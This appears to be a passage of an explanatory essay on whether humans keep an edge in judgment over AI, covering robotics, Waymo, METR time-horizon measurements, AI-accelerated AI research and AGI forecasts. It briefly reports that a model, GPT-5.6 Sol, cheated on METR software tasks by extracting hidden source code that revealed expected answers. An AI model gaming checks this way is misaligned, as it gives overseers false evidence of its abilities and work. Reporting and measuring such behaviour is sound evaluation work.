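General models may also take over the planning, leaving robot companies to solve only the movements. Théophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, wants to build models for tasks of five to ten minutes and expects general AI companies to handle longer ones. Frontier models' success against VLAs in the RoboColosseum trials makes this plausible. Digi24's *Vor avea un impact economic uluitor* (2026), a Romanian summary of an article in The Economist, reports that by some measures language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months. It doesn't name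 the measures, so the claim is hard to assess.

Planning can't make up for unreliable movements, though. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and can't recover from a failure, it will complete a 20-step chore only 36 percent of the time. Understanding AI also doubts that planning and movement separate so neatly, because people often learn something during a small step that changes the whole plan. A cook who feels that a pan's handle is loose will choose another pan. For a robot to do the same, its movement model would have to identify the loose handle as important and send that information to the planning model.

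### Driverless taxis

Driving is the physical task in which machines have come furthest. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. It had served five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that September, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which hurts profits but doesn't indicate bad driving.

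A Waymo car can still request guidance from remote staff in uncertain situations, such as a blocked road. Waymo says its technology is "always in control from pickup to destination". In the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), Brooks objects that promoters have quietly changed the meaning of "self-driving", which once excluded any control by a remote driver.

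There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often the cars need help. At 51,000 rides a day in California, help on one ride in a hundred would mean about 500 requests a day, while help on one ride in ten would mean about 5,000. Cars that needed help on one ride in ten would be much less independent, even if passengers couldn't tell the difference. But a car that stops and asks for help in the right cases shows better judgment than one that guesses.

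The speed of Waymo's expansion suggests that much of its system's driving skill carries over between cities. Within one week in October 2026, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). One was San Diego, which had opened to the public eight weeks earlier. But Waymo maps each new area and tests its cars there before it admits passengers, so an opening date doesn't show how well the system drove when it first arrived. Crashes and requests for help per mile in a city where it had never driven would be better evidence.

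Driving also avoids much of what makes housework hard. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, so it needs no model of how they bend or spill. It controls little more than its direction and speed, whereas a human hand can move in about two dozen ways. The passenger supplies the destination, and traffic laws settle many conflicts between goals. As Second Thoughts points out, a car in trouble can usually pull over or brake, while a household robot that freezes might leave a pan on the stove or trip the person it was helping.

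Waymo therefore seems to have succeeded mostly by working within a bounded domain, which people have made very large through effort that began with a Google project in 2009. The system generalizes within that domain, since no two trips are alike and nobody could have programmed a response to every street scene. This is strong evidence that a narrow system can work outside tightly controlled conditions, but not that it has general physical skill, since nothing suggests that the same system could load a dishwasher.

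Repeating the effort for every household chore would be expensive. Understanding AI argues that companies have already used conventional machines to automate most of the single tasks that justify so much work. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse in May 2026, a Galbot robot took around 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and Galbot had to train it to pick up each new product the warehouse added.

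## Arguments and forecasts on whether the gap will last

Waymo's engineers needed many years to make machines reliable in one physical domain, driving. People will keep an advantage in judgment for a long time if every other domain takes as much effort, but they may lose it within a few years if progress in a few fields soon carries over to the rest.

### Judgment that nobody can check quickly

Developers have improved reasoning models fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If testing a program takes a minute, 1,000 computers can score 1.44 million attempts a day. No developer can collect millions of scores for decisions like a laboratory director's choice of a new line of research, because the director may wait two years to find out whether the choice was good, and the result will partly depend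 on luck.

In November 2026, the evaluation organization METR published tests that included both kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the results. Models are still improving exponentially at some tasks that a computer can check. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

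Checkability doesn't fully explain where agents succeed, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 69 percent of communication tasks inside the company, but only 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Software is much easier to test automatically than a message to colleagues. The communication tasks may have been easier, but these figures don't fit a rule that agents are good only at what a computer can check.

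Developers can also replace a slow check with a quick one. They can have a reward model score open-ended answers or, as HiL-Bench did, reward an agent for asking good questions. But a model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the work. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. A rough measure of good judgment will probably be easier to exploit than an exact check.

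People also learn poorly from slow and noisy results. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the field is regular enough to learn and the expert has had good opportunities to learn it. They trusted the intuition of experienced firefighters more than that of stock pickers. Where feedback is scarce, machines may be hard to train, but the experts they are compared with may not be very good either.

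### How errors add up

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors applies to any long task, but an agent that corrects itself does better than his formula suggests. If it has an independent chance e of making an error at each of n steps, and notices and repairs a share c of its errors, it completes the task with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))^n

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps, 1% errors per step | Success over 100 steps, 0.1% errors per step |
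|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
| Half | 61% | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 99% |

Repairing nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many.

An agent can repair some kinds of errors more easily than others. When a program crashes, the agent can detect the error. If the agent has misunderstood what the client wants, the program may run normally and the error may go undetected until the client sees the result. If it emails a confidential file to the wrong person, noticing the mistake a second later doesn't help. Errors of judgment are often hard to detect or impossible to undo, like these last two, so self-correction will probably help less with them than with programming errors.

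The calculation also treats failures as random slips, which they often aren't. METR usually gives a model six attempts at each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, only about 3 percent of tasks would show six identical results. GPT-5 therefore failed largely because certain tasks were beyond it. Another attempt wouldn't help with those tasks, but training the model on a missing skill might let it succeed at them consistently.

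### Many narrow services instead of one general system

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general capability doesn't require a general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating or designing circuits. Some of the services would build new ones for unfamiliar kinds of tasks, so together they could do everything a general agent could.

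If Drexler is right, narrow systems could take over most work even if no single system ever acquired general judgment. The gap would then hardly matter for recurring work, but it would still matter when nobody knows which service to use. Suppose a shop is losing customers because roadworks have closed its car park. A pricing service recommends a discount, and an advertising service recommends more advertising. Somebody has to notice that neither service covers the problem. The gap would also matter in a one-off emergency, which doesn't provide the time or examples needed to build a new service.

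Drexler thought people could go on choosing goals and deciding between the proposals of AI services. Developers have since mostly given one broad model access to specialized tools instead. That model has to choose the right tool for each problem, so it needs the judgment that Drexler's design would leave to people.

### Tests that machines have passed

People who expect the gap to close can point to many tests that once seemed to require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion 18 years later but could only play chess. Hofstadter had misjudged chess, so Deep Blue's win provided little evidence about general intelligence.

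Recent results are harder to dismiss in this way, because broadly trained models have passed many different tests. Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 on which experts with doctorates scored 65 percent and the best model scored 39 percent. Models overtook the experts within roughly a year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had to translate the problems into formal notation, and the computing took days. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think worked from the problems in ordinary language and reached the gold-medal standard within the time limit. The problems were new and the organizers certified the score, so leaked answers or generous marking can't explain the result.

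These were still exams with definite answers. On open-ended engineering problems in machine-learning research, the result depended on the time allowed. In a comparison cited by Margondai and colleagues, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. That comparison is old for this field, but it shows why researchers began to measure how long a task a model can complete.

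### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure that METR now uses. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly by paying them to try it. It then fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the human time and h is the 50 percent horizon, the curve can be written as

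chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person.

The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon because a model's success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer. The model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones, so tasks must be much shorter before it succeeds at 80 percent of them. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that when METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, the model had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8.

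Margondai and colleagues also cite a simpler model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of the task. That would put GPT-5's 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes. At 99 percent reliability, Ord's model gives a horizon of about two minutes, and the earlier curve gives about half a minute. Employers would most like to know the 99 percent horizon for unsupervised work in which mistakes are serious, but METR doesn't report one because it would need many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could make the result unreliable.

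METR (2026) calculated in January that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024, though it corrected some of the underlying figures in March. Claude Mythos Preview then reached a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

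METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks.

The speed of the trend is better established than its level. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

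A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI systems as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so past growth is a weaker guide to the future than the straight line on METR's chart suggests.

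*How to game the METR plot* raises a different worry, that most of the tasks are of kinds developers are already training their models to do. It also notes that an earlier version of the task set had only 14 tasks in an important range, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

### From test tasks to real work

Naam estimates from results inside the companies that agents succeed on 80 percent of real research tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from general test scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

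Part of this gap comes from how researchers measure human time. METR's testers are new to each task, and someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a substantial gap of about threefold remains at OpenAI. It probably reflects unclear goals and missing information, which METR's well-specified tasks don't have.

Agents are improving at real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

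The choice of measure can shift a forecast by years. The table shows when agents would complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, if we extrapolate from three starting points at two speeds of progress.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
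| 4 hours at 80%, METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 5.4 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's tasks, October 2026 | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

These dates only extrapolate trends, and nobody knows whether any of those trends will hold. Naam argues that the horizon for OpenAI's real work has grown much more slowly than METR's. If so, even the date in the last row may be too early.

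### AI systems that help to build AI

The dates these extrapolations give could all be too late if AI speeds up its own development. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI.

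If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, AI could advance very quickly. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

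Work that AI can't yet speed up may also limit the effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

This equals 2 when s is about 55 percent. Even if AI did that share instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to 2.2, because the other 45 percent would take as long as before. The employees may have overestimated their productivity. In addition, s will grow if AI learns to do more of the work. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in computing, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times.

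Choosing ideas is one part of the work that people still mostly do. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers said that people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the researchers developed some of the ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher said his main idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

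Faster research might close the gap if it produced a new way of learning, such as one that lets a model keep improving on the job, but not if it only made models better at well-specified tasks.

### What the forecasts are about

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of its milestones is an AI system that can fully automate AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of reaching this milestone in 2027 slightly below 50 percent and presents that estimate as more cautious than the group's own view. AI research happens mostly on computers, and much of it has measurable results, so machines could reach this milestone while still doing badly at housework or management.

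In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and a "general" one in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in a school mathematics exam and master an old Atari game. To count as general, it must pass harder tests and assemble a model car from instructions. The four years between the dates therefore partly reflect how difficult people think robotics is.

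The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their median date for AGI as 2050, compared with 2047 for forecasters with especially good records. To count as AGI, AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single lagging occupation can delay the date for years, however good AI is at the rest. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. This implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

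Even the same experts can give very different dates for nearly the same thing. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers implied an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Both questions cover physical work, yet 2047 is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's date for non-physical work alone.

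| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI fully automates AI research | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes four tests on a computer | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" | One system passes harder tests and builds a model car | 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines beat people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats most professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
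| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Much of the spread in forecasts therefore comes from differences in the milestones and their wording, but people also disagree about the facts. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 will usually expect the other milestones soon afterwards, because automated researchers could work on them. The institute's median expert evidently either doesn't expect AI research to be automated that soon or thinks some occupations will take decades to automate even if it is.

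### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in 1985 they were still far from it. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but one did so 19 years later. Hut's forecast, unlike Simon's, was about a single game with clear rules.

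More recent forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems earned gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s forecasts depends on the measure. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo noted that its curve put the 80 percent horizon at 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes, and doubted that any model would reach 4 hours in time. None did, but by Naam's figures Claude Mythos Preview reached it only a few months later. Another commenter noted that the best score on a programming test was 75 percent, when the scenario required 85 percent by the end of that month. Naam calculates that the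 scenario is too optimistic by a factor of more than 100 on real research tasks, though *AI 2027* had warned that test results might not match real work.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were too low, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would soon return to slower growth, but METR's tasks were by then too short to show whether growth had slowed.
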